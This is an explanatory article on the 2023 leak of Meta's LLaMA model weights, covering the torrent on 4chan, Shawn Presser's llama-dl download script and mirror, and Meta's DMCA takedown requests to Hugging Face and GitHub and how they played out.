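# Meta's attempts to take down the leaked LLaMA weights, 2023

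## What was LLaMA, and what was Meta trying to restrict?

LLaMA (short for Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. Meta published a paper on LLaMA and the code for running it, but gave the models themselves only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody shared all four models as a torrent, and a link appeared on the message board 4chan. Meta complained to Hugging Face and GitHub, two sites where developers share files, and both took material down, but copies kept circulating.

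Meta made most information about LLaMA public from the first day but held back the weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper Meta released with the models, described the design, the training settings and the share of the training text that came from each source.

### Weights, and why a copy of them is enough

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program lays out a fixed series of calculations, and the weights determine what those calculations produce. During training, computers run text through the model, compare each prediction with the word that actually came next, and adjust the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After about a trillion words and word-pieces ("tokens"), the weights contain whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or television plots.

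Training LLaMA was expensive, and anyone who copies the finished files avoids that expense. Touvron and colleagues trained the largest model for about 21 days on 2,048 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors of the time. Their figures for the final training runs of all four models add up to 1.77 million processor-hours. An A100 cost around $2 an hour to rent, according to the independent AI researcher Shawn Presser, who posted the transcript of a press interview as shawwn (2023). At that price, the final runs cost about $3.5 million. The full bill was higher, because the team estimated that the whole project, including trial runs, used more than three times as much electricity as the final runs.

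Running the model from a downloaded copy takes few steps, and none of them involves Meta's servers. According to Meta's README for *LLaMA*, the user installs the software and starts an example script, giving it the locations of the weights and the tokenizer on their own disk. The tokenizer is a small file that determines how text is split into tokens. The script then completes two sample prompts.

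Anyone with a copy of the weights can also change the model by training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs a tiny fraction of the original training because the model already has its general knowledge. In their one fine-tuning experiment, Touvron and colleagues briefly trained the largest LLaMA model on written instructions, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%.

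By contrast, a company that offers a model only as an online service, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can log what people ask, filter the answers, close an account or shut the service down. Once the weights are out, the developer can do none of these things to a copy on somebody else's computer. The NTIA, the US government agency that advises the president on telecommunications, said in a July 2024 report on openly released models that developers cannot rescind access, and that if a site such as Hugging Face removes the files, people who already have them can share them by other means. The report was about deliberate release, but its reasoning applies equally to a leak, because the files work the same way however someone got them.

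### What Meta released, and to whom

Meta announced the models on 24 February in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), offering them in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. The LLaMA paper calls the third model 33B, but its folder in Meta's download script is labelled 30B. All four were base models, which continue a text and have not been trained to answer questions politely or refuse requests.

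Anyone could get LLaMA's code, but the code could not run the model without the weights. Meta released both the download script and the inference code, which runs a trained model, under version 3 of the GNU General Public License. This standard open-source licence lets people use, change and share software as long as they share it under the same terms.

To get the weights, a researcher filled in a Google form. Meta said it would decide case by case, and it invited applications from academics, people in government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Approved applicants received an email containing a signed URL (a web address with a built-in key), which they pasted into the download script. The script fetched the files one by one and compared each with a checksum, a short code that shows whether a file has arrived intact. Presser, an outsider, inferred that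 Meta probably generated a separate link for each person, which would have let it trace a link that got out.

Under Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT*, a licensee could copy, distribute and modify the software solely for non-commercial research, and could not transfer these rights or grant them to others. Meta banned commercial and production use, military and nuclear uses, surveillance and biometric processing. The bans also covered modified versions and text the models produced. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could end it at any time by giving notice.

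However, ending a licence removes a permission without deleting the files, and the agreement has no clause requiring a former licensee to delete anything. It also does not mention weights. Meta defined the licensed "Software" as programs, algorithms and code, and granted rights under its "copyright interests". Meta thus assumed that it had such interests, though whether anyone can hold a copyright in weights is a separate and harder question.

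The New York Times reported in *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company, and by July 2023 Meta had counted more than 100,000 requests for access. After the leak, two US senators complained that Meta's vetting appeared to have been minimal, in a letter that Josh Hawley's Senate office published with *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They may have been right, but the leak is weak evidence of minimal vetting. Every approved applicant received a complete working copy that any one of them could share, and even careful screening would struggle to prevent that across thousands of people.

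### Meta's reasons

Meta's announcement said only that the restrictions were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*, a fact sheet for users, warned that the models had not been trained with human feedback and could produce toxic or offensive text and false information. It listed misinformation among the possible harmful uses, and advised against building LLaMA into any application without further assessing the risks. Touvron and colleagues at Meta had tested for toxicity by having the models complete about 100,000 prompts. The largest model's text scored as the most toxic, and scored as more toxic still when the prompts asked for a polite and respectful completion.

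The company also had worries that it did not publicize. According to people The New York Times interviewed, Meta's legal and policy teams resisted an open release, and Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, told Mark Zuckerberg that it could draw the attention of regulators. The staff were thinking of the scrutiny that followed the 2016 US election. The sources were anonymous and spoke months later, but their accounts fit the compromise Meta reached.

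Meta's access policy was a compromise, because the company also wanted many researchers to use the models. It argued in its announcement that researchers without large computing budgets could not study language models properly, and that this was holding back work on bias, toxicity and false output. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg described Meta as "committed to this open model of research", according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases LLaMA to democratize access to large language AI models* (2023). In the announcement, Meta wrote of "publicly releasing" LLaMA, then explained a few paragraphs later that people would have to apply for access. After the leak, Meta defended the policy as a way to "balance responsibility and openness", in a statement quoted in Nellis's Reuters report *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims* (March 2023).

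### Why people wanted the weights in 2023

LLaMA was very good for its size by the standards of early 2023. Models were usually compared with GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020 and offered only as a service. Touvron and colleagues reported that their 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests, including five of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which they had a GPT-3 score. The 65-billion-parameter model was roughly level with Chinchilla and PaLM, large models that DeepMind and Google had described in papers but not released. It beat Chinchilla on all but one of the common-sense tests for which both had scores. On MMLU it scored 63.4%, below Chinchilla's 67.5% and the largest PaLM's 69.3%, and the team suggested that this might be because the training data included too few books.

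So LLaMA was not the best language model of its day. The same paper lists an OpenAI model at 77.4% on MMLU. But outsiders could not download any of these rivals, and the team judged that the downloadable models, such as OPT and BLOOM, did not compete even with the mid-sized version of PaLM. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, concluded in 2023 that the leak had made LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public.

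LLaMA's small size mattered as much as its scores. Meta had trained small models on more text than usual because a developer pays for training once but pays to run the model every time somebody uses it. Touvron and colleagues noted that the 13-billion-parameter model ran on a single graphics processor. This low hardware requirement was meant to help poorly funded laboratories, but it helped hobbyists just as much.

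### How big the package was

Meta stored each weight in two bytes, so the files for a model with 6.7 billion weights take up 13.4 billion bytes, or 13.4 gigabytes (GB).

| Model | Weights (billions) | Size at two bytes each | Weight files | Processor-hours to train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 13.4 GB | 1 | 82,432 |
| 13B | 13.0 | 26.0 GB | 2 | 135,168 |
| 33B ("30B") | 32.5 | 65.0 GB | 4 | 530,432 |
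| 65B | 65.2 | 130.4 GB | 8 | 1,022,362 |
| All four | 117.4 | 234.8 GB | 15 | 1,770,394 |

The total size of the leaked files is within 0.2% of this calculation. Presser's *llama-dl*, a page of download instructions posted under the name shawwn in March 2023, lists the total as 235,164,838,073 bytes, or 219G in the binary units that many computers display. Rounding and a few small accompanying files can explain the difference. The match is good evidence that the torrent held all four models at full precision.

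The full set of weights was 235 GB, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. It took 98 minutes to copy at the 40 MB a second that Presser recorded on a server in Chicago. Most people did not need the full set, and they could shrink the part they needed by quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits but loses some accuracy. The largest model shrinks from 130 GB to 65 GB at one byte per weight, and the smallest takes up little more than 3 GB at half a byte.

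### How copies spread, and how a copyright holder gets them removed

The simplest way to share model weights is to upload them to a model-hosting site. On Hugging Face, the best-known one, users create a page for a model and upload the weights, which anyone with access can download with a line or two of code. The company that runs the site can delete the page, but that doesn't remove mirrors, which are copies of the same files at other addresses.

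GitHub mainly hosts code, but a few lines of code can direct a computer to weights stored elsewhere. A GitHub user can copy another user's project into their own account with one click. GitHub displays this copy, called a fork, as linked to the original, but the fork belongs to the person who made it.

A torrent has no central copy to delete. It splits the files into small pieces, and each person who downloads them also sends pieces to others. To join, a newcomer needs only a short string of text containing a fingerprint of the files, which anyone can paste into a forum post or a chat. The files remain available as long as someone with a complete copy leaves their computer connected.

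A company in Meta's position can use the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, against the hosting sites. The law protects websites from liability for what their users upload if they follow its complaints procedure, a protection known as the safe harbour. Sites have a strong motive to comply, since damages can reach $150,000 for a single infringement. According to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, the company checks whether a notice meets the formal requirements and leaves the merits to the two parties.

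To have material removed from GitHub, a copyright owner sends a notice, under penalty of perjury, that identifies the work and the material said to infringe it. If the complaint covers a whole repository (a project's folder of files), GitHub disables the repository promptly. If it covers only some files, the user first gets about one business day to remove them. A user who thinks the complaint is mistaken can send a counter-notice. GitHub then restores the material unless the complainant shows within 10 to 14 days that it has filed a lawsuit. GitHub publishes the notices and counter-notices it receives, with personal details blacked out, so outsiders can read what a company alleged.

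When GitHub disables a repository, its forks stay up unless the complainant has named them too. If the network has more than a hundred repositories, GitHub may disable all of them at once, but only if the complainant swears that they have reviewed a representative number and believe that all or most infringe as the original does. The takedown procedure covers only copyright, so Meta could not use it to complain that somebody had broken the terms of a research licence or might use a model dangerously, which were the concerns behind the restrictions.

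## How did the weights leak, and how did they spread in the first days?

The weights were on 4chan about twelve hours after the first public posts by people Meta had approved to download them. On 1 March 2023, a user of Meta's LLaMA repository on GitHub asked whether anybody had been approved. At 04:21 UTC on 2 March, another user reported having approval but failing to download the files, and three minutes later a third described trying to load the 7B model. These times come from *llama issues 3*, a dataset on the research archive Zenodo that lists questions and proposed changes posted in the repository. Some recipients may not have posted, so Meta could have sent its first links a little earlier.

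### The 4chan post

Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* has the most detailed account of the 4chan post. A user called "llamanon" shared the torrent on the site's technology board at about 9:45 pm Indian time (16:15 UTC) on Thursday 2 March. The post was in a long-running thread called AI Chatbot General, where people tried out new chatbots for role-play.

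The post almost certainly went up on Thursday. At 23:05 UTC that day, mid-afternoon in California, somebody asked Meta on GitHub to add a link to the torrent, so the torrent must already have existed. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* dates the post to Friday, 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also gives Friday, which may be when most people heard about it. The Indian magazine is the only source for the exact hour.

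The magazine also wrote that the torrent held only the smallest and largest models, 7B and 65B. This is harder to reconcile with the records of Shawn Presser, an independent researcher. He wrote that his download script fetched all four sizes and was just a faster version of the torrent, and the file list he added on 5 March covers all four. He also estimated that the torrent would take about six hours to download at 11 MB a second. That is correct for the full 235 GB, but the 7B and 65B files total only 144 GB and would have taken less than four hours.

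The torrent Presser used was circulating by Friday evening, when another user asked for help with it in Meta's repository. Nobody could have added the two middle models to it later, because changing a torrent's contents produces a new torrent with a different fingerprint. So either the magazine got the sizes wrong, or llamanon first shared a smaller torrent and a complete one overtook it within about 30 hours. The second explanation is possible, since CyberScoop mentioned a variety of torrents. Either way, all four models were out by the end of the second day.

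### The pull requests

Thursday's request to Meta was a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files. Anyone with a GitHub account can open one, and the project's owners decide whether to accept it. This one was titled "Save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". According to Analytics India Magazine, the person who opened the request posted the torrent link along with the address of the Google form that Meta used for applications, apparently to mock the process. A second pull request offered a torrent of an alternative set of weights.

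Meta had still not replied to the first pull request on 25 March, according to Wikipedia's article on LLaMA as it stood that May. Pull requests are public, so the proposal advertised the torrent on Meta's own project page whether or not Meta accepted it. It also seems to have gone out by email to people who followed the project, since on 6 March a puzzled user quoted its title from an email and asked how to download the model. By then another user had opened an issue headed "Hello 4chan" to complain about the number of 4chan users in the repository.

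The torrent worked badly at first because its speed depended on other users uploading the files, and in the first days few people had a complete copy. On Friday evening, one user saw no complete sources and asked whether somebody could put the files on Google Drive instead. Early on Saturday, another had waited half an hour without the download starting.

The weights then spread to ordinary web hosting. At 16:41 UTC on Saturday 4 March, somebody opened a pull request asking Meta to link to copies on Hugging Face, explaining that the torrent was "extremely slow". These copies were more convenient to download, but an identifiable company hosted them, and Meta soon complained to it.

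### The leaked download link

Presser found a much faster source than either, a server belonging to Meta. He described this in an interview with The Verge on 6 March, and archived versions of the README (the instructions page) for his script, llama-dl, record some of the same events as they happened.

Presser had started downloading the torrent, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While waiting, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found Meta's download script, which still contained the leaker's personal link. The link still worked, and it downloaded the weights directly from Meta's server at up to 220 MB a second. Presser was experimenting with LLaMA about half an hour later.

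Presser then put a script containing the link on GitHub and announced it on Twitter. Anyone could now get all four models by pasting one command into a terminal. He wrote in the first README that people should enjoy the link "before Facebook notices and shuts it off". He conceded that knowingly using a private link meant for somebody else might be illegal, but doubted that Meta would risk its reputation among researchers by pursuing people for it.

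Presser published the script mainly because he thought individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He also thought it made little difference, because "determined hackers can get it themselves anyway" from the torrent. His own experience suggests otherwise, since he was determined and technically skilled and still lost patience with the torrent. The script mattered most for people less determined than he was.

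Before announcing the script, Presser checked the files he had downloaded from Meta by pointing a torrent program at their folder. The program compares each piece with the torrent's fingerprints and shares only the pieces that match. It began uploading at once, making his machine a new complete source for the torrent. Presser took this as proof that the script was safe to use. The test also supports the authenticity of the leak, because it showed that the files in the torrent were the same as those on Meta's server. For a few hours, anyone else who used the script could also download the files from Meta and share them through the torrent.

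### The shut-off and the mirror

The link stopped working in the early hours of Sunday 5 March, US Central Time. Presser said in the interview that this happened within two hours of his announcement, and wrote in the final README that it was "a couple hours" after the script went up. At 2:43 am he added a note saying that Facebook had closed the link.

Presser inferred from the failing downloads that Meta had shut off the link. Such links can also expire on their own, and Meta's server had been refusing some approved users since Friday. But a deliberate shut-off is more likely, because this link had been in a public torrent for at least a day and a half, probably longer, and stopped working within hours of a widely read announcement. The timing also suggests that Meta either had not looked inside the torrent or had not acted on what was there until Presser publicised it.

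Presser already had the files but needed an affordable place to host them. Hosting companies usually charge an "egress fee" for every gigabyte that leaves their servers. At, say, ten cents a gigabyte, each download of the full set would have cost him about $23.50, and a thousand downloads would have cost $23,500. Presser had run into this problem when distributing a version of OpenAI's older GPT-2 model. This time he used R2, a storage service from the internet company Cloudflare that charges no egress fee.

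At 3:58 am Presser noted in the README that the mirror was ready and that the script now pointed to it. That was 75 minutes after the previous note, though he told The Verge it had taken 90. He had tied the download command to a fixed version of the script to prevent tampering, so people who had copied the old command had to come back for a new one. The only other change for them was the speed.

For the full 235 GB, the routes compare as follows.

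| Route | Speed | Time for all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Torrent, as Presser described it in the interview | below about 4 MB/s (implied) | more than 16 hours |
| Torrent, as he measured it on 4 March | 11 MB/s | about 6 hours |
| Mirror on Cloudflare R2 | 40 MB/s | 98 minutes |
| Meta's server, through the leaked link | 200 MB/s | about 20 minutes |

Presser timed the last two himself, at 98 minutes 12 seconds and 19 minutes 21 seconds. His two figures for the torrent differ, but they could both be right if he was describing different moments. A torrent program bases its estimate on the current speed, which changes as people join and leave.

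Meta's intervention added 78 minutes to the download for somebody with a fast server, after a gap of a little over an hour with no working script. For many people at home, the download would have been no slower, because a household connection of 100 megabits a second carries at most 12.5 MB a second. At that rate the full set takes more than five hours, however fast the source is. For them the mirror's advantage was that it was steady and simple to use.

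It is not clear how many people used Presser's mirror. He said that his post announcing it had more than 140,000 views by 6 March, and assumed that thousands of people had downloaded LLaMA as a result. He gave no download count, and views are weak evidence of how many people downloaded 235 GB of files.

Meta could switch off the link, which led to its own server, but not the torrent, so the torrent could have stayed available even if Meta had acted. A few days after the leak, Analytics India Magazine concluded from the torrent's continued availability that Meta had apparently taken no action.

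### Could Meta identify the leaker?

Meta could probably trace the leak to a particular applicant if it kept ordinary records. If every approved applicant got a signed URL with a different key, Meta would only have to search its list for the key in the torrent to see who had received it. Presser said he would be "shocked" if the company didn't do this.

However, Presser was guessing at how the approval system worked. Analytics India Magazine went further and wrote that Meta had added the identifier specifically to catch leakers, but it cited nothing from Meta. The ordinary purpose of a signed link is to keep people without approval off the server, and it may have been traceable only as a side effect.

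Even a perfect match would have identified only the person who received the link, not necessarily whoever made the torrent. The recipient could have passed the link to a colleague, or somebody could have broken into their email. Because Meta was sending links to outside researchers, Presser did not think the leaker worked for the company, which seems reasonable.

One user in Meta's repository wondered whether the company had also hidden marks in the weights to show whose copy had leaked. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked version with the official one and that they matched. This is some evidence against hidden marks, because an exact comparison should have turned up differences if Meta had marked each recipient's copy differently.

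No news report appears to have named the leaker or identified the person behind the pseudonym llamanon. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. It may have privately identified someone and cut off their access, but it has not said so.

### Early disappointment

Many of the first people to try LLaMA thought it was poor. On 2 March, before the torrent had spread far, a user complained in Meta's repository that neither the 7B nor the 13B version could answer a question or even continue a text sensibly. When asked how to build a website in ten steps, the model repeated the request over and over. When Presser released the script, he wrote that LLaMA was probably not as good as OpenAI's models and complained that one of the mid-sized versions could not identify Captain Picard.

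Two days later, Presser had changed his mind and blamed Meta's example code. A language model produces a probability for every possible next token, and separate code picks one. Meta's code had no repetition penalty, a setting that makes recently used tokens less likely, so the model could get stuck in a loop. He also thought that its "temperature", which controls how random the choice is, was too high. After adjusting these settings, he found the output close to that of GPT-3. This was his impression, based largely on how well LLaMA wrote about Star Trek. Presser had already shared the improved code by the time of the interview, and on 7 March he pointed to it from the download page.

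Hardware was also a problem. Even the unmodified 7B model needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory, according to Analytics India Magazine, and almost no home computer had that much. Over the first weekend, people used quantization to run it on an Nvidia RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. Somebody else ran it on an ordinary desktop processor at several words a second, and 4chan users wrote a step-by-step guide. Presser quoted a user who was running the largest model, 65B, on a single rented A100 for $1.50 an hour.

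None of these people needed anything else from Meta. When Meta's code turned out to be flawed, outsiders could fix it because they had the weights to test the code on.

### Meta's statement

Meta gave the press a short statement, quoted most fully in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. The company said it wanted to share advanced models with researchers so they could help evaluate and improve them, and that it had shared LLaMA the same way as its earlier language models. It acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but said it still believed in its release strategy. Vice and CyberScoop attributed the statement to a spokesperson, and The Verge to Joelle Pineau, the managing director of Meta AI.

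Vice noted that Meta did not deny the leak, but Meta did not quite admit it either. Its phrase "tried to circumvent" understated what had happened, because people had already succeeded by then. Meta also did not say in the statement whether it would tighten its approvals, look for the leaker or try to get the weights back, although it was already complaining to websites that hosted copies.

Meta's position was that one leak did not discredit its approach, and Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, reported that the company would continue its open research practices. Meta had a reasonable case, since the alternative was to give researchers no access to the weights. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, worried that the leak would push companies in that direction. She told The Verge that ignoring the terms of good-faith releases would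 make relations between researchers and the public more adversarial and make future releases harder.

Chris Meserole, who ran an AI policy programme at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was harsher about the outcome. He told CyberScoop that Meta was now "in the worst place of all", because the model was still relatively closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. The application process continued, with delays. On 7 March, two days after Presser's mirror went up, a user asked in Meta's repository where to download the 7B weights and added, "Still waiting for the email."

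## What did Meta ask Hugging Face and GitHub to remove, and what happened?

Meta sent its first known takedown requests on 6 March 2023, the day after the leaked download link stopped working. It asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights that users had uploaded. Two weeks later Meta complained to GitHub about llama-dl, Shawn Presser's project for downloading the weights, and GitHub disabled 403 repositories.

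### The request to Hugging Face

According to Wikipedia's article on LLaMA as it stood in May 2023, somebody proposed on 4 March that Meta's own GitHub page link to copies of the model on Hugging Face. Meta asked Hugging Face to take down those repositories, and Hugging Face complied. The person who proposed the links presented them as a way to save bandwidth, but the proposal also showed Meta where the copies were.

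The request does not seem to be public, but a sentence from a staff note about one of the repositories describes it. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted it online, and Vice quoted it. According to the note, Meta wanted "this published model" removed because the uploader had no permission to distribute "Meta Properties", which made the upload either copyright infringement or "improper/unauthorized use". The repository was already offline when Vice published its article on 7 March.

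Delangue also cautioned users against uploading LLaMA's weights to the internet. Hugging Face exists to help people share models, but each new upload was likely to bring another takedown notice, and the company had to act on valid notices to keep its safe harbour.

It is unclear how many repositories were removed or whether the uploaders objected. Wikipedia mentions several repositories, while Vice mentions one user's.

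Vice called the removed page a GitHub repository and attributed the staff note to GitHub, almost certainly by mistake. Delangue runs Hugging Face, so he would have had easy access to a message from its staff. The phrase "published model" also fits Hugging Face better, since each page there is a model, while each page on GitHub is a project. GitHub's transparency page says it posts every valid takedown notice in a public archive, but the only known notice there from Meta about LLaMA is dated two weeks later.

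The other accounts are less useful than they seem. Wikipedia's editors wrote that the repositories were on Hugging Face but cited Vice's article, so they must have corrected Vice, perhaps after looking at the links in the 4 March proposal. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions copies on both sites and takedown requests from Meta, but doesn't specify which requests concerned which site.

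### The notice to GitHub

The GitHub complaint is much better documented, because the archive holds its full text. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) is dated 20 March, 15 days after Presser pointed his script at a mirror on R2, Cloudflare's storage service. OpSec Online LLC, a contractor that polices brands and copyrights online, sent it on Meta's behalf. GitHub redacted the signer's name.

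In its letter, OpSec accused GitHub of hosting or facilitating "the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's content, and warned that nobody could "exhibit, reproduce, transmit, or otherwise distribute" it without written permission. People don't stream or exhibit language models, so OpSec seems to have used a form letter designed for films or television. The letter and the Hugging Face staff note both use the terms "Meta Properties" and "improper/unauthorized use", so Meta probably used the same template both times, and perhaps the same contractor.

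The words "improper/unauthorized use" added nothing to the complaint to GitHub, because the DMCA procedure covers only copyright.

OpSec identified the work by the name LLaMA and the address of Meta's February announcement. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* asks for complaints to be "as specific as possible", and this one was vague. Meta had used the name LLaMA for a paper, some code and four sets of weights, and had released them on different terms. Anyone could copy the code under its open-source licence, so OpSec was wrong to suggest that all copying of LLaMA needed written permission. Meta's complaint makes most sense as one about the weights, but the word "weights" does not appear in the letter.

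OpSec identified the infringing material only by the address of llama-dl. It named no file and did not explain how the project infringed anything. The closest it came was the stock phrase about "facilitating" downloads, which does describe what Presser's script was for.

OpSec wanted GitHub to cut off access immediately and to confirm in writing that it had done so and had taken "appropriate actions" against the account holder. GitHub reserves the right to close the accounts of people who may infringe copyright, but decides case by case. Presser seems to have kept his account, since the transcript of his interview with The Verge was still on it in June 2024. OpSec closed its request by reserving all of Meta's other rights, which left Meta free to sue Presser later.

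### What OpSec swore to

OpSec did not swear that Presser had infringed Meta's copyright, although GitHub tells complainants that they make their notices under penalty of perjury. OpSec made several statements and committed itself more firmly to some than to others.

| Statement | How OpSec made it |
|---|---|
| GitHub was hosting or helping people download content to which Meta held the rights | As a belief, based on information it had received |
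| Neither Meta nor the law permitted this use of LLaMA | As a "good faith belief" |
| Most of the forks infringed as much as llama-dl did | As a belief, after reviewing a "representative number" |
| The information in the notice was accurate | As a plain statement |
| OpSec could act for the owner of a right that somebody had allegedly infringed | Under penalty of perjury |

On an ordinary reading of the letter, the oath covers only OpSec's authority to act. GitHub tells complainants that their "sworn statement would apply" to the statement about forks also. But OpSec put that statement far from the sentence about perjury, which doesn't mention it.

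Even the oath about authority assumed that Meta owned an exclusive right. If nobody can own copyright in model weights, OpSec may have been trying to enforce a right that did not exist. That would still fall far short of perjury, which requires knowingly lying, and in March 2023 lawyers had hardly begun to debate whether weights could be copyrighted.

A user who contests a notice has to commit to more than its sender does. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, they must swear to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake, give their name, address and telephone number, and agree in advance that a federal court can hear a case against them. GitHub also warns them that they might get sued. Presser therefore had to risk being sued personally by one of the world's largest companies to contest a form letter that Meta could hire a contractor to send.

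### From one address to 403 repositories

GitHub took down 403 repositories although OpSec had named only one. The other 402 were forks.

GitHub normally leaves forks up because their owners may have changed them heavily or have a lawful use for them. But OpSec used GitHub's exception for networks of more than a hundred repositories, stating that it believed most or all of the forks infringed "to the same extent" as the original, llama-dl.

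GitHub supplies this sentence, and OpSec copied it word for word. It uses "I", although the rest of the letter uses "we". OpSec did not say how many forks the writer had looked at, which ones, or what was in them, and GitHub's rule does not require it to.

GitHub's archive entry is timestamped 20:26 UTC on 21 March, the day after the letter's date. In a note at the top, GitHub explains that it applied the notice to the whole network because the network contained more than a hundred repositories and OpSec had made the required allegation.

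OpSec's allegation that the forks infringed "to the same extent" as llama-dl was probably true as a comparison, since a fork starts with the same files as the original and there was little reason to change a short download script. But it would still be true if llama-dl infringed nothing, because its unaltered forks would then infringe nothing either.

Anyone who had turned a fork into something different would have lost it along with the rest. They could send a counter-notice to get it back, but GitHub warns in the introduction to its archive that re-posting removed content without following the proper process breaks its rules.

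GitHub did not rule on whether Meta was right. In a copy of the same introduction, GitHub says that by publishing a notice it does not "make or imply any judgment about the merit of the claims". However, GitHub says on its transparency page that it blacks out any reported address where it could not determine that there was a violation, and it left llama-dl's address visible. Someone at GitHub may therefore have looked at the project and found the complaint plausible. But the company's guide describes a check for little more than whether a notice is complete, and the transparency page may describe a practice that began after 2023.

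### A script, not the weights

llama-dl did not contain any of LLaMA's weights. It consisted of a short script and a page of instructions, and the 235 GB of files that the script fetched were on Cloudflare's servers. The instructions also included a link to the torrent, which Presser had used to check his files. GitHub therefore removed 403 copies of the directions to LLaMA, and no copies of LLaMA.

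Presser himself added to the confusion. Under the username shawwn, he opened his instructions by writing that the repository "contains a high-speed download of LLaMA", which readers could easily take to mean that the repository held the model.

The distinction affects what Meta could complain about. The people who uploaded the weights to Hugging Face had copied Meta's files and were distributing them, while Presser was using GitHub to tell others where to get them. This can also be unlawful, as GitHub notes in its guide to counter-notices that distributing software can infringe copyright if the distributor induces people to use it for infringement. Meta could have argued that Presser did this by inviting everyone to download LLaMA with a single command, or complained about the mirror, where he had copied the weights himself. OpSec made neither argument in its letter.

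Meta had little to gain from complaining about the text of the script, because Presser had adapted it from a download script that Meta had released under an open-source licence.

Meta could also have made a claim under the DMCA's ban on getting around technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work. Its personal download links were arguably such a measure, and Presser's script used a leaked one in its first few hours. But by 20 March the script no longer used Meta's servers. GitHub also handles this kind of claim much more cautiously than an ordinary copyright notice, which got Meta a result in about a day. The complainant has to explain what the measure is, how it controls access and how the project gets around it. GitHub's lawyers and engineers then review the claim, and the company contacts the project's owner before disabling anything. If GitHub can't tell whether the claim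 is valid, it leaves the project up.

### A counter-notice with blanks in it

Presser published a draft counter-notice, written by a language model and dated 31 March, ten days after GitHub disabled his project. The page opens with the instructions to the model, which were to dispute Meta's claim "on the basis that neural networks trained on public data are not copyrightable". The text of Meta's notice and the model's reply follow.

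The reply contained four arguments that LLaMA was not the kind of thing that copyright protects. It did not mention that llama-dl contained no copy of LLaMA, probably because the model's instructions described the project as "distributing" LLaMA. But the absence of a copy was Presser's simplest objection, and it fitted the legal test well, since a counter-notice has to allege a "mistake or misidentification".

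One of the four arguments was that most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain. Presser had particular reason to doubt this. Under the name shawwn, he had told The Verge that he created Books3, a large collection of books, many of them under copyright. Meta had used Books3 to train LLaMA, so it was enforcing its copyright claim against someone who had supplied part of the training data.

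Presser could not have filed the draft counter-notice without changes, because GitHub requires people to fill in every field and the name, postal address, telephone number, email address and signature were placeholders in square brackets. The draft had most of what else GitHub asks for, including the address of the disabled project, the oath and the agreement to accept a court's jurisdiction. It also lacked a sentence confirming that the sender had read GitHub's guide, but GitHub does not reject counter-notices for omitting it.

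We can't infer much from the blanks about whether Presser sent a finished version. Few people would post their home address and phone number publicly, and he could have filled them in privately.

### How llama-dl came back

Presser probably did send a counter-notice. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, a news column from early 2024, summarizes a Business Insider article by Kali Hays on the dispute. According to the column, the user filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection, the same argument as in Presser's draft. GitHub restored the material, and Meta did not appear to have taken any further legal action, according to the column.

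The column is a second-hand account and is imprecise about some details. It describes the material on GitHub as some of LLaMA's "specifications", and Meta's complaint as one about code. Its account of the outcome is more reliable, because the project did come back.

No copy of Presser's counter-notice seems to be public, although GitHub normally publishes complete counter-notices, so it is unclear exactly when GitHub restored llama-dl. If he filed on 31 March, GitHub's waiting period of 10 to 14 days would have ended between 10 and 14 April 2023, but he may have waited for months. GitHub had restored the project by early 2024.

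The restored page supports the column's account. Copies stored in 2024 and in November 2025 show the same download command as before the takedown, and the latest dated note on the page is from 7 March 2023. So Presser got the project back without removing what Meta had complained about, either because he filed a counter-notice and Meta did not sue in time, or because Meta withdrew its complaint. GitHub also publishes withdrawals, and there is no sign of one for this complaint.

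GitHub would have restored the project without deciding who was right. It did the same in a better-documented dispute over Multi Theft Auto, a fan-made Grand Theft Auto modification. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’*, GitHub disabled Multi Theft Auto's repository in December after a complaint that it contained leaked source code. The developers filed a counter-notice on 22 December, and GitHub restored the repository when Take-Two, the games' publisher, did not sue. TorrentFreak thought it unusual that the complaint had left out the repository's forks, which suggests that Meta's inclusion of forks was fairly routine.

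Even with a good claim, Meta might have decided that a lawsuit was not worth the trouble. It would have had to ask a judge whether anyone can own copyright in model weights, and the judge might have said no. Winning would have kept a download script off GitHub, but the torrent would have stayed up.

It is unclear whether the 402 forks were also restored. By February 2026, llama-dl was drawing little new interest. SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects, listed it with 4,143 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), only one of them added in the previous month.

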